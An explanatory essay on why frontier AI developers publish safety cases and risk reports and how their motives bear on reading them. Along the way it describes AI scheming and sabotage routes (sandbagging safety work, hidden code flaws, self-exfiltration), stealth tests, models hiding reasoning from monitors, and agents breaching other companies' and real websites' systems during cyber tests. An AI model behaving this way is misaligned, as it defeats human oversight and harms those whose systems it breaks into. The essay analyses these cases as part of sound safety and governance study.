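# Why AI developers publish safety cases, and how their motives should affect the way the documents are read

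## What is a safety case, and which ones have AI developers published?

A safety case is a document that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use under particular conditions. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal start of the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Railways, petrochemical plants, aerospace firms and defence ministries took it up later. Since 2025, a few frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have published documents of this kind about their own models, often before any law required it.

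Companies do not usually volunteer long accounts of how their products might contribute to a catastrophe. Publishing a safety case therefore raises the questions of what the people who decided to publish it hoped to achieve, and whether knowing their motives should change how a reader treats the document.

### The four parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) provides one of the definitions that later work in AI relies on, which divides a safety case into four parts. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds: which system, which users and which safeguards. The objectives are the requirements the system must meet to count as safe enough. The arguments are the claims used to conclude that the system meets those requirements. The evidence is whatever supports those claims, such as test results or reports from outsiders who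 tried to make the system misbehave.

In their own sketch, a developer wants to offer a large language model to anyone with a free online account. The scope describes the model, the form of access and the monitoring. It also includes an expiry condition: the developer must write a new case once later improvements have used up a margin equal to about a year of expected progress in prompting and tooling. The objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks certain dangerous capabilities, so it could not cause harm on that scale even if it tried. The evidence consists of test results for each capability and a record of how experts chose which capabilities to test.

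Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument. The argument is that the model will not cause harm Y because it cannot do X, and nobody can use it to cause Y unless it can do X. A critic can object that the tests may have understated what the model can do, or that there may be a way to cause Y without X. Good test scores answer only the first objection, and only partly, which is why Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must be more than a collection of safety information. The developer has to explain why the information is enough, and the starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until that explanation is convincing.

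### Who writes, who reviews and who decides

A safety case normally exists to inform a decision, such as whether to release a model. The developer writes it, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and the people with authority over the decision use it. In an AI company acting on its own initiative, senior management would make the decision. In nuclear power, a regulator has to approve the case before anyone gets a licence to build or operate a plant.

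None of this requires publication. Buhl and colleagues say one drawback of using safety cases in regulation is that they may stay partly secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the regulator is doing its job. A developer could write a case, have it reviewed and act on it without publishing it, so the decision to publish needs its own explanation.

Feakins and colleagues, writing from the field of safety engineering, complain that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. In safety engineering, work on a safety case begins when the system is being designed and continues until it is retired. AI researchers mostly argue, after training is over, that tests found nothing too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that a plane not crashing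 in tests is only one late part of the argument.

### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

AI companies publish several other documents that a newcomer could mistake for safety cases. One is the safety framework, a company-wide policy on which risks the developer will test for and what it will do about them. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. A developer can follow its framework fully and still not have a safety case because, as Buhl and colleagues explain, the case must also justify the framework by showing that following it avoids unacceptable risk.

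A system card accompanies the release of a model and covers its test results and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, classes all three models in the family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and describes safeguards fitted to each model "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks". That phrase is close to the conclusion of a safety case, so the two kinds of document can be hard to tell apart. To distinguish them, readers can check whether the developer sets out the steps between the measurements and the conclusion in enough detail for someone to disagree with a particular step.

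Anthropic has mostly avoided the term "safety case" in its titles and calls its documents risk reports. Its 2025 policy committed it to prepare an "affirmative case", for future models above a certain capability threshold, that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models (models pursuing goals their developer did not intend) to acceptable levels. Staff called their practice version a risk report instead. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that "safety case" might imply they had achieved a level of risk fixed in advance, whereas they were only describing what they believed the existing level to be. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, lead author Bowman (2025) added that in other industries the term suggests rigorous methods built on decades of failure statistics, which AI safety does not yet have. He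 still thought the document could reasonably be called a safety case, as the talk's title suggests.

Of the four parts, the practice version has a scope, arguments and evidence but no objective, which Anthropic openly acknowledged. The omission is also convenient, because a developer that sets no standard in advance cannot fail to meet one. If it only reports a level of risk, it can at worst turn out to have estimated badly, and it breaks no promise by reporting a higher level next time.

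### What developers have published

Anthropic's series of documents began in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections and published a report on them. AI Safety Levels are the company's scale of protective measures. The report covered misuse by people, especially attempts to get help making weapons.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025) makes an inability argument about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. It argues that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both a basic awareness of its own situation and the ability to evade oversight as well as the top few per cent of humans. The researchers built eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. In a typical stealth test, the model works as a personal assistant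 and must also make the user miss a meeting without getting caught. The models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell short on both abilities. If the premise about what harmful scheming requires is correct, the argument could still hold for a model that had one of the two.

Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, released on 28 October 2025, is much broader. Here, sabotage means misaligned actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report is about 60 pages long and took about six months to produce. Most of the last several months went into gathering information from hundreds of people about who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how fast anyone would respond.

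Anthropic (2025) first defends three general claims about Claude Opus 4: it is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work; it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, even when instructed to; and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across interactions. The report then considers nine routes to catastrophe. These include the model deliberately doing poor work on safety research, planting hidden flaws in code to help future models, copying itself out of the company's control, and tampering with decisions inside a major government. For each, the report assesses how far the general evidence, the company's monitoring and any route-specific obstacles rule out catastrophe by that route.

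Bowman's team had hoped for a tidier case with three separate arguments: that the model could not commit sabotage, that it did not intend to, and that the company would catch it if it tried. None of the three was strong enough alone. Bowman said that without monitoring, models could already "do a lot of quite scary things". The team also could not rule out rare lapses in which something disrupted a model's normal behaviour, and no frontier developer had all the monitoring that the third argument needed.

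They concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". They did not quantify it, because they did not think anyone understood the nine routes well enough to agree on a figure. They felt least able to rule out a model leaking proprietary information to damage Anthropic, but they also considered this route the furthest removed from catastrophe. An internal review team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, endorsed the overall rating with reservations.

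Judged as an engineering safety case, the pilot had a writer and two reviewers but no decision to inform, because Anthropic had already determined that Opus 4 fell below the threshold at which its policy would require such a document. The pilot also came late. Opus 4 had been released in May, and the main body of evidence ended on 20 August. By the time the pilot was published, Anthropic had two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the authors said their conclusion did not cover.

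Anthropic had committed to writing a sabotage report for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would no longer have to rely on difficult judgements about whether a model had crossed the threshold. Its next report, the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, followed from that commitment. METR (2026) dates the first version to 11 February 2026 and received a revised one on 3 March. Anthropic again rated the risk "very low but not negligible". The report listed eight routes instead of nine, because leaks intended to damage the developer no longer had their own heading. Anthropic had planned from the start to publish shortly after the model's launch, so the public could read the argument only after the launch decision had been made, though Anthropic's managers may have read it earlier.

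In the same month, Anthropic widened its assessment from a single model to all its models, including those that only its own staff use. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for February also considers the safeguards around the models. Anthropic rated the risks from sabotage and from help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. It rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risk from novel weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty". It added that its continued work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". This is a standard of sorts, but a much looser one than a limit on deaths per year, because a large enough benefit can offset almost any danger.

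Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on a model named Claude Mythos Preview, followed in April. The second company-wide report came out on 14 August and runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported, and disclosed a more capable model that it had no plans to release. The misalignment argument in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) now rests on eight numbered claims, and one section is a review of the assessment written by Claude, the company's own model.

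The documents from these two developers, by date:

| Date | Author | Document | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3 safeguards report | Protections against misuse, Claude Opus 4 |
| 2025 | Phuong and colleagues, Google DeepMind | Scheming inability case | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 28 October 2025 | Anthropic | Pilot sabotage risk report | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| 11 February 2026 | Anthropic | Sabotage risk report | Claude Opus 4.6 |
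| February 2026 | Anthropic | Risk Report | Whole company |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic | Alignment risk update | Claude Mythos Preview |
| 14 August 2026 | Anthropic | Risk Report | Whole company, up to 15 July |

OpenAI's nearest equivalents go by other names. On 28 September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines that call full safety cases an "aspirational north star" that the company was still building towards. The guidelines go further than Anthropic's reports in one respect, because OpenAI wants developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. That would move the argument into the development process, which is part of what Feakins and colleagues ask for. In November the company added *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes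 its safeguards from training to release.

Google DeepMind also writes reports under its own safety framework. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company estimates the harm people might do with the model's help in making weapons, and warns that such estimates are highly uncertain. Meta took part, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the AI agents these companies use internally. METR is an outside organization and wrote the report itself, so the report tells us little about why a developer would publish its own.

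### What "published" means

Developers usually redact risk reports before publishing them. Anthropic said it removed text from its pilot report if the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or if it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify doing so. Anthropic's technical staff could read the full text. METR received drafts both with and without the redactions, as it notes in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and Anthropic asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

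The amount of missing text varies. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) lists five passages in its copy as nonpublic evidence. Anthropic removed an entire appendix, including its title, from the February 2026 Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under terms that let Anthropic veto the review.

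Some of the evidence was never in the reports, so counting the blacked-out passages understates how much is missing. While preparing the pilot, Anthropic gave METR extra documentation on how it had ruled out the higher capability threshold for Opus 4, along with an internal team's report on that evidence, but left both out of the published document. Outside readers can follow the argument from claim to claim, but for some of the evidence they have to take Anthropic's or METR's word.

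## What reasons do developers give for publishing?

Developers have explained their safety documents in policies, blog posts and talks. Most of the reasons they give are for writing such a document, and only a few are for making it public. A developer decides whether to write a safety case or risk report, whether to publish it, and in what form. The form covers the title, the timing, the redactions and whether outside reviews appear alongside.

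### Three decisions and the people who make them

A developer can write a safety case without publishing it. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues think safety cases are for now most useful for decisions inside a company. Their paper for the British government's AI Security Institute, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, describes an incident team that learns from social media that someone has found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The team consults the safety case from the model's release to see whether the existing safeguards are enough. In another example, engineers use an evolving safety case to decide whether to train a model to refuse questions about stealing money from a bank. Neither use requires publication, which Buhl and colleagues mention only as something they can imagine happening later.

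Developers can also have reasons for how they publish a safety case. Anthropic released the argument in its pilot sabotage report, with redactions, together with two reviews that raised doubts about parts of it. It could have published only the conclusion, or waited until authors and reviewers agreed. Bowman and colleagues did not endorse every concern in the reviews. They thought more time might have settled some of the disagreements, but considered the subject too timely to wait.

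Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the company's specialists assess the risks and draft each risk report, and other staff criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide whether the company's plans can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, are normally told of the decision afterwards. However, they must approve the report themselves if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

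Lawyers are most likely to influence what gets redacted. Anthropic names four grounds for removing text, without ruling out others: legal duties such as export controls and contracts, intellectual property, public safety, and privacy. A lawyer who removes a paragraph because of a contract may have had no say in the decision to publish and no opinion about it.

"Anthropic's motive" is shorthand for the motives of several people. A researcher may hope that other companies will copy the method, while the chief executive may be thinking about legislators. The motives of whoever could have stopped publication matter most. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has committed it to publishing a risk report every three to six months, so even those people have less to decide each time. To find the motive behind a particular report, a reader now has to ask why the company made that commitment.

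Motives also differ from effects. Bowman and colleagues credit the pilot with changes to how Anthropic trains its models, meant to make the models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. These changes are evidence of a motive only to the extent that the people who approved the pilot hoped for something like them.

### The reasons on record

Bowman and colleagues give four reasons for the pilot exercise. Anthropic's policy would one day require an "affirmative case" about misalignment, and the company had never prepared a complete one, so the team wanted to run into the difficulties early. They also wanted to find gaps in the current safeguards and to try out a process of internal and external review that the company could later depend on. Finally, they released the result "in the spirit of showing our work". Only this last reason is about publishing, and it explains little,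 because it leaves open who should check the work and what should happen if they find a mistake.

Anthropic published its next report to keep a commitment it had made when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, according to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). There, Anthropic describes the commitment as one to write sabotage reports, and the document it released as "the external-facing version" of one. The commitment explains the timing of the release, but not why Anthropic made the commitment in the first place. It did so to avoid relying on difficult judgements about thresholds, which is again a reason to write reports rather than to publish them.

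In an older entry in the same log, from October 2024, Anthropic came closer to giving a reason for publishing. It wrote that its goal since the first version of the policy had been to offer an example that other companies might draw on. It also described its own lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving some basic techniques out of other tests. It hoped that sharing its experience would help establish good practice across the industry. Anthropic was writing about its safety framework, but the same reasoning would apply to a risk report.

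By version 3.0, Anthropic was giving more outward-looking reasons. It said that its governance commitments should promote "internal and external accountability", and that it wanted outside reviewers' judgements to carry weight with the public and its employees. It reserved the right to cover extra models in a risk report as a contribution to general discussion. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for improving its safeguards. It hoped the roadmap would motivate staff to do work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities, and would inform policy debate. It describes the purpose of the risk reports more modestly, as giving detailed information about its models and explaining whether it believes the benefits justify the risks.

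Google DeepMind's safety researchers mostly describe benefits inside the company. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) say that Google's safety framework has kept the company aware of severe risks and led it to start on safeguards well before it needed them. Their example is probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity. Probes are hard to install because they affect many parts of Google's systems, so an early start helped. They also say that the team's risk assessments drive internal governance.

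Shah and Farquhar say the tests behind Google DeepMind's scheming safety case measure what a model could do with nobody watching, and whether it could evade a monitor on tasks that require difficult reasoning. Neither of these technical uses explains why the company published the case. Shah and Farquhar do state public aims for some of their other work. For instance, they hoped that a study of one experimental model would set standard practices for judging how transparent such models are. They may have had a similar hope for the safety case, but they do not say so.

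OpenAI gives different reasons for different documents. In May 2026 it announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was meant to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The document serves as both the company's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI keeps a separate safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, for its own purposes. One of the aims listed there is to "build trust", which includes working with outside experts to build confidence that the company is meeting its commitments.

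OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is a blog post from 1 September about a model the company was preparing to release, the first it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it wanted to be open about the risks that remained. It also needed to explain a recent failure, in which its agents had compromised another company's systems during a cybersecurity test and OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks as a result. OpenAI also warned customers that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, and called Astra "our most aligned model to date". The post is partly a product announcement, so openness about risk can hardly have been its only purpose.

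OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases for training followed later that month. OpenAI called them initial and said it was working on a framework to codify the practices. The Chinese business journalist 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI was publishing them for transparency and to invite feedback.

Any company would be comfortable giving these reasons in public. None of the three developers says in these documents that it published to discourage legislation or reassure investors, and none would be likely to say so if it were true. The stated reasons are good evidence of some motives, but they don't rule out others.

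### Karnofsky's three goals

Holden Karnofsky has explained in unusual detail what responsible scaling policies like Anthropic's are for. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. There he worked on the ASL-3 safeguards report, co-wrote the pilot sabotage report and led the drafting of version 3.0 of the company's policy. He set out his reasoning when version 3.0 appeared, stressing that the views were his own. He was writing about the policies, but his goals for them also help explain the reports that companies publish under them.

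His first goal was to create forcing functions, which are arrangements that make a company act urgently on something it might otherwise put off. For example, if a company announces that training a model with a certain capability would be unsafe without a certain safeguard, it will work hard to have the safeguard ready, because falling short of its own public standard would be embarrassing. The commitment does not have to be unbreakable for this to work.

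The second reason was to create a testbed for policy. If several developers already use a safeguard, a government can require it with less political resistance and less doubt about whether it is practical. Karnofsky hoped that the law would require at least what developers were already doing voluntarily.

The third reason was to work towards consensus and common knowledge about the risks and possible remedies. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. An official who privately suspects that a model could help someone make a weapon is in a much stronger position if the developer has published that finding, because the developer can no longer dispute it.

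The three goals need publicity to different degrees. Common knowledge requires it, at least among the people concerned. A testbed needs regulators to see what companies do, but they could do that in private meetings. A forcing function needs an audience whose opinion matters to staff, which could be the public, the board or colleagues.

Karnofsky says that getting companies to pause development voluntarily was never a core goal, though he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving many people the impression that it would do so. He was defending a revision he expected to upset some people, so he had an interest in describing the original goals as ones the new policy still meets. But older evidence supports him on pausing. METR's 2023 introduction to the idea suggested an escape clause for companies whose less careful rivals kept going, provided they openly admitted they were no longer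 scaling safely.

### Self-discipline

A developer may publish to control its own future behaviour. Karnofsky and Bowman both describe this motive as insiders, and their evidence for it is more concrete than most of what developers give for their other reasons.

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it wanted a document to explain to its board and the public why it believed it had met its own standard. Karnofsky also found the process of writing it useful. The team had to collect information from many sources, and having it all in one place helped them understand much better where the safeguards were weakest and which parts of the argument mattered most.

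The report kept influencing decisions after it was published. Anthropic uses automated filters, called classifiers, to block requests for help with certain weapons. When staff considered exempting a customer from the filters or changing how the filters worked, Karnofsky says, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update to the report. Staff could still make the change, but whoever wanted it had to be ready to defend it in writing.

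Anthropic later turned this habit into a rule. Under version 3.0, it says it will keep its practices in line with what a risk report describes, or track and report any noteworthy departures. Karnofsky's story is suggestive but incomplete evidence of self-discipline. He has seen many decisions of this kind but gives no example of one that the report changed.

Karnofsky gives a mixed assessment of the wider policy as a forcing function. The clearest success was resistance to jailbreaks in a few dangerous subjects, which he believes Anthropic would not have achieved without something very like the policy. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate. Engineers had to build the filters into live products and keep them fast and inexpensive to run, while other staff handled complaints from wrongly blocked customers and made sure that partners selling the models on other platforms applied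 the same filters. Karnofsky is still unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

Karnofsky found the results for security more disappointing. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security capacity more aggressively, which he thinks was good. But it also concentrated attention on preventing theft of the company's models, and he worries that more ordinary security work suffered. The next level of protection was harder still because it would have required holding off state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach it in time without slowing development drastically, perhaps for years. Staff lost their sense of urgency, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models did not need that level of protection. He now thinks forcing functions work best when the target is ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's managers could be sincere about disciplining themselves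 and still direct the effort to the wrong place.

Bowman describes similar benefits from the six months of work on the pilot sabotage report. His team had worked on misalignment safety cases for more than two years, including detailed exercises about imaginary future models. Working on a real model changed their priorities considerably, because they had to find out exactly which security systems and research methods the company had. They found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered for two or three of the report's nine routes to catastrophe. They also realised that a neglected method for studying the inside of a model could make part of their argument much stronger. Bowman thinks other developers should try the exercise, if only for the list of improvements it produces.

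### What self-discipline leaves unexplained

These benefits are a good reason to write a safety case, but most of them would have come without publication. Bowman's team found the file-permissions problem while preparing the report, and would have found it even if the report had gone only to the board and METR. Publishing the report also could not have made Anthropic more careful in deciding to release Claude Opus 4, because it had made that decision five months earlier.

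OpenAI's guidelines for training include several ways to discipline the training team without relying on outside readers. Under the guidelines, someone must write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team must respond to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the training run. Safety also counts in performance reviews, and internal oversight bodies can read the case. OpenAI does promise to publish the findings of its investigations into serious misalignment incidents, along with the improvements it makes afterwards. If the company carries out these measures, they could restrain a training team more directly than a public report would, because a veto can stop a run before it starts.

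Publishing a document makes it harder for managers to revise it quietly or forget about it, because the public can compare it with later versions. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old policy was effective mostly because everyone in the company knew that a goal was public and had the leadership's support. That gave safety staff an argument to use with busy colleagues who did not report to them. On this view, publication can influence employees even if the public does not read the document closely, as long as employees believe that somebody might.

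This argument works best for goals and descriptions of safeguards, because a company can later fail to live up to them. A developer that wanted only to bind itself could publish a few pages of them, much as Anthropic does in its roadmap. It would not need to publish a long argument about how its model might sabotage safety research, with a critical review attached. Publishing that argument also has drawbacks, because staff have to decide what to redact, and competitors and critics can read whatever remains. Authors who expect hostile readers may be tempted to soften awkward findings that they would have reported frankly to their own board.

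Self-discipline is therefore a much better explanation for writing these documents than for publishing their full reasoning. The other motives in the table all depend on readers outside the company. No developer discussed here has said that it publishes to pre-empt regulation, but the table includes this motive because a company that had it would have good reason not to say so.

| Motive | Intended reader | Hoped-for response |
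|---|---|---|
| Self-discipline | The developer's own staff and managers | They meet public goals and think twice before weakening a safeguard |
| Accountability | The public, journalists and independent experts | They compare the company's conduct with its statements and object when the two differ |
| Setting a standard | Other AI developers | They adopt similar safeguards and publish documents of similar quality |
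| Being understood by those it depends on | Customers, investors, employees and governments | They understand the risks well enough to keep working with the company |
| Building common knowledge about risk | Researchers, governments and other developers | They agree on which dangers are real and what would reduce them |
| Getting criticism | Outside safety researchers | They find mistakes and suggest better methods |
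| Complying with the law | Regulators | They accept that the developer has met its legal duties |
| Influencing regulation | Legislators and regulators | They write rules that draw on practices the developer has already tried |
| Pre-empting regulation | Legislators and regulators | They drop, delay or weaken a binding rule |

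## Does publication make a developer accountable to the public?

A developer that publishes to be accountable wants outsiders to be able to hold it to what it has written. They can do this only if they learn something they could not otherwise know, can check it, and can act on it. Outsiders who cannot check a disclosure have to take it on trust, and unless they can also respond to what they find, the developer has little reason to behave differently.

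Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is a good test of all three conditions. The company admitted several embarrassing failures in it, and METR read a private version, so outsiders know something about what the public version left out.

### What the August report revealed

Most press coverage led with the rise in the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", as The Next Web reported, but recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain. Senior staff had argued for both ratings.

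The Next Web considered another disclosure more serious. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those filters did not run on the platforms where paid contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could have found the gap by checking the usual records. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

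Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had typed. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 other flagged transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but that it was now more likely that similar, undiscovered gaps existed.

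It also corrected its previous report. In February it had rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low, without considering the contractor platforms. It now says the risk at that time was low. Readers in February could not have caught the mistake, because the company did not know about the gap either. Publication cannot make a company answer for something it has not noticed, but reporting every few months at least gives it a regular occasion to admit what it has found since, and anyone can look up the earlier rating.

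The third disclosure was the unreleased model, which Anthropic calls Model 2 and rates somewhat above Claude Mythos 5. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to diagnose problems that its researchers had faced. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them and Mythos 5 on 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. Outsiders usually follow AI progress by watching product launches, so they would otherwise have had no sign of a model that the company never meant to launch.

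These disclosures changed at least one critic's mind about the value of the reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he was sceptical of them at first and was wrong. Anthropic told readers a good deal that was new to him, including things he found "rather alarming", though nothing had obliged it to. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those it reported, but had not expected the company to make them public.

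Some of those mistakes affect how far anyone can trust Anthropic's monitoring, which relies heavily on reading the reasoning its models write before they answer. If training rewards a model for how that reasoning looks, the model may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of it. Anthropic disclosed that the scoring process had accidentally been able to see this reasoning in 5.1% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and in smaller shares for four other releases. More than once, the company had believed it had removed almost all such leaks and then found others.

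Mowshowitz's praise was conditional on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it". Anthropic describes the failures it published as a representative sample, so there are others it did not publish. The report improved his opinion of Anthropic's candour, but it also left him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments. Both effects are roughly what one would hope for from a document meant to inform the public.

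### What readers could check

Outsiders can check whether a risk report is consistent with itself and with other public documents. Mowshowitz did this with Anthropic's misalignment rating. One of the report's eight claims rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The overall risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so he rejected Anthropic's suggestion that its arguments might still support an overall rating of "very low".

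Mowshowitz also compared the report with Anthropic's other disclosures. The company argues that its monitoring would probably catch a seriously misaligned model. But its models had broken into real websites during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic had noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. He asked whether a company that missed this would notice something subtler.

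Readers can also compare successive editions. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them. According to The Next Web, it now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may significantly help relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. Anyone with both versions can see that the models might have met the old one, though there may be good reasons for the new wording.

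Facts are much harder to check. The public can't read the 62 transcripts or find out whether the search that found them missed others, so readers depend on someone with access to the company's records.

Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review the draft on misalignment. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes. It describes the draft as candid and largely faithful, but objects that Anthropic completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about how well aligned its models are. According to the review, Anthropic could have published an abstracted version instead, and "the public record is poorer for its absence".

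Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this criticism and calling it fair, though a company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer of the company's case for trusting it. The public now knows only that an important incident took place. Mowshowitz worries that it may be worse than the incidents Anthropic described.

### The public and private versions

Outsiders can compare what Anthropic said publicly about the speed of its research with some of what it said privately. In the public report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) quotes the private version that METR read. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two "plausible".

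The figure of two matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold there. According to Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic regards this as an early warning of a process in which each model speeds up the creation of the next, until a year brings a thousand times the usual progress or far more. The public sentence placed the company below the threshold, while the private version left open whether the company had reached it.

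Anthropic's public statement, "less than two", agreed with its best estimate. But METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic does not seem to have protected anything by leaving out the doubt. A rival that reads that the factor is "probably just under two, but possibly over" learns nothing about how to speed up its own research, and Anthropic had already said publicly that the speed-up was significant. The extra words would have helped only readers trying to judge whether the company had reached its threshold.

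Those readers had to wait almost twelve weeks. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published days later, agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the private material, thought Anthropic had probably crossed it by the time she wrote.

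### The evidence missing from METR's assessment

On the same day, METR published a much larger study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, based on internal data and interviews with staff. Most of the team judged that the company's models were probably improving at clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. They also thought AI probably accounted for most of the speedup.

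Some of this evidence is public. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many benchmarks, and included models that the company had never released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models' scores alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz thinks the scores no longer fit that pattern once the internal models are included.

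METR's main analysis of the index gave an acceleration factor of about 1.9. But Brinsa reports that the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The figures in the index are therefore consistent with almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling. METR had other reasons for settling on about two, but outsiders cannot examine many of them.

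According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove. Mowshowitz points out that they included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly do so. A government deciding how urgently to act would want to test that finding more than almost any other, but it cannot do so without the redacted analysis.

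METR acknowledged that readers were relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, publicly agreed that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to move faster.

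This explanation fits a concern for safety and a concern for profit equally well. If a faster race between AI companies is dangerous, publishing instructions for going faster would be irresponsible. A company that cared only about its lead would also keep them secret. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but he accepts them if there would have been no assessment without them.

### What outsiders could do

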